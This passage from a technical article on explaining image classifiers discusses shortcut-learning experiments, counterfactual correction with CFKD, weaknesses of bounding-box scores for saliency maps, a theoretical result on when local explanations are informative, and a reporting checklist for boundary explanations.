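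For four of their five data sets, they used 800 pictures for training and 200 for validation. The fifth has 1,507 pictures of ovarian follicles, split into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut. The table gives the results, where "after correction" means after applying Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), a method that uses counterfactual images.

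| Data | Shortcut | Validation accuracy | Worst group, test | Average over groups, test | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | background brightness | 97.5% | 1.8% | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Faces, smiling or not | opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 7.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Faces, blond or not | gender | 92.0% | 38.2% | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Breast-cancer tissue | colour cast from the hospital | 99.0% | 9.2% | 55.3% | 78.7% |
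| Ovarian follicles | size of the follicle | 89.3% | 48.1% | 72.5% | 83.9% |

The shortcut in the follicle data occurred naturally. In the other four datasets, Delzer and Bender controlled how strongly the shortcut predicted the class. High validation accuracy hid the problem because the validation pictures contained the same shortcut.

Apart from the square's position and some noise, pictures in Squares differ only in two brightness values, so Delzer and Bender could plot the network's decisions for every combination of the two. The boundary depended almost entirely on the background. If a boundary map for this network ranked the red square as most important, that would be strong evidence that the map was faulty.

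A map can also miss the shortcut even when it locates the boundary correctly, because the smallest change that switches the class may be a faint adversarial pattern. The reviewer can check for this by changing only the background's brightness until the class switches, then comparing the size of that change with the distance to the boundary. If the boundary is much closer, the map may show the smallest change correctly but not what the network normally uses.

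CFKD gives indirect evidence that counterfactuals can reveal shortcuts. For each training picture, it generates realistic altered versions that the network assigns to the other class. A teacher checks whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered version to the training data with the original label. In the experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert.

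CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions, which suggests that many of its counterfactuals exposed the shortcut. But on a second version of the cancer data, average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and the worst group's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The counterfactuals came from a diffusion model and a smoothed copy of the classifier, so the results don't show that the nearest boundary point would work as well.

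Delzer and Bender also tried to find the shortcuts from saliency maps. They used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person can look for different decision strategies. It worked well on Squares, but on smiling faces only 20% of the pictures in one of the small groups belonged there, and they couldn't get usable groups for blond hair. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually drew the groups by hand, and finding good settings took a lot of trial and error. A reviewer who didn't know about the shortcut might not have found it.

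Readable maps didn't necessarily lead to good groups, and less readable ones often worked very well on Squares. The quality of the groups seemed to depend instead on whether maps were consistent within a group and different between groups.

SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a feature nobody had planted, such as a black bar across some of the tissue images. A correct map may therefore highlight features other than the planted shortcut. If a map highlights something unexpected, the reviewer should alter that feature and check whether the network's output changes before marking the map as wrong.

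### Why overlap with a box is a poor test

Many studies score a saliency map by how well it fits a box people have drawn around the object. If we drew such a box around the red square in Squares, an accurate map would score badly because the network uses the background. A map that highlighted anything red would score very well, even though it doesn't depend on the network.

The same thing can happen with photographs. If a network recognises a boat from the water around it, a map that highlights the boat scores better against the box drawn around the boat than a map that correctly highlights the water. Objects also tend to be near the centre of a photograph, so even a map that always highlights the middle can score fairly well.

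Box scores therefore measure agreement with human expectations. They are weak evidence for the boundary-based maps that did well on ImageNet, and they are even harder to interpret when the maps come from different networks, since one network may use the object more than the other. Before using a box, the reviewer should check that the class stays the same when the background is replaced and changes when the object is covered. If both are true, a map's fit to the box is more relevant, although it still doesn't show that the map highlights the right part of the object.

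### When an explanation carries information

Some explanations can pass practical tests and still reveal almost nothing about how the classifier treats other inputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make this precise. Their definition starts with F, the set of functions that the classifier might be, given what we already know about it. We then learn two things about an input x₀:

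- The classifier's output f(x₀) leaves only the functions in F with that output, a set called F_predict.
- The explanation leaves only the functions in F_predict for which the same explanation is valid, a set called F_explain.

The explanation is informative if F_explain is strictly less complex than F_predict. The measure of complexity is how well a set of functions can match random labels. Draw n random inputs x₁, …, xₙ and give each a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity is

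Rₙ(F) = average over the draws of [the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) for any g in F]

For example, the output and gradient of a linear function at one input determine the whole function. F_explain then contains only that function, so the gradient is informative.

For the set of all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1, the gradient is not informative at any input. This is because we can take the function that best matches the random labels and change it in a tiny neighbourhood of x₀ to give it the required gradient. If the neighbourhood contains none of the random inputs, the function matches their labels as well as before. The same argument applies to functions that are almost linear but have tiny, steep ripples.

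Limiting the size of the gradient doesn't solve the problem, but the gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how quickly it can change. Alternatively, the person giving the explanation can guarantee such a limit within some radius of x₀. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta's bound relies on the same condition.

Günther and colleagues call any input with a different class a weak counterfactual, and the nearest such input a strong counterfactual. A strong counterfactual therefore guarantees that every closer input has the original class. Strong counterfactuals are informative for arbitrary continuous or differentiable functions and for decision trees of unlimited depth, but weak ones are not informative for any of these.

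Suppose a classifier has a single feature and assigns class A to an input at 0 and class B to a point at 5. Without further information, the class could change at 4.9 or at 0.001, and it could change many times in between. A guarantee that the class stays the same within 4 of the input rules out every classifier that assigns B anywhere between −4 and 4.

The proof for strong counterfactuals uses only this guaranteed region, so a verified lower bound on the boundary distance should also be informative, even if the nearest boundary point is unknown. In the 1-Lipschitz networks described earlier, the score provides such a bound. Practical searches return weak counterfactuals, however small the change they find.

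An explanation can be informative without being useful. With one random input, the complexity for all differentiable functions falls from 1 to 1 − p/2, where p is the probability that the input falls inside the guaranteed region. If the region around a photograph contains only invisible alterations of it, p may be tiny. The guarantee still helps us assess how fragile the decision is, but we learn little from it about other photographs.

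The negative results also assume that very little is known about the classifier. Training doesn't produce arbitrary functions, and Günther and colleagues point out that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature. In practice, though, someone has to establish such a property for the network in question. Collecting more explanations of the same kind doesn't help, because a finite number of uninformative explanations is still uninformative under their definition. They conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing and high-risk uses unless the developer supplies this information about the classifier.

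### What to report

An explanation also applies only to the model that produced it. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) examined classifiers with the same fixed internal features but different final layers. Changing the final layer moved the boundary relative to the data and altered the counterfactuals, while accuracy stayed largely the same. An input's class was easiest to change when the input was close to the boundary and had many real examples of the target class nearby.

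The tilted-boundary example is an extreme case, since its two classifiers are equally accurate but their maps rank the features in opposite orders. The 2026 study leaves networks trained end to end for future work, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in them. Even so, a reviewer shouldn't accept an old explanation for a retrained model just because the accuracy hasn't changed.

Along with the exact version of the model, a boundary explanation should state:

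- the norm used to measure the change;
- the units or scaling of the features, and any limits on their values;
- the contrast class, or that the search allowed any other class;
- the search method, including its implementation and settings;
- the upper bound on the distance, and the lower bound if a verifier supplied one;
- the number of restarts, and how much the distances and maps varied between them.
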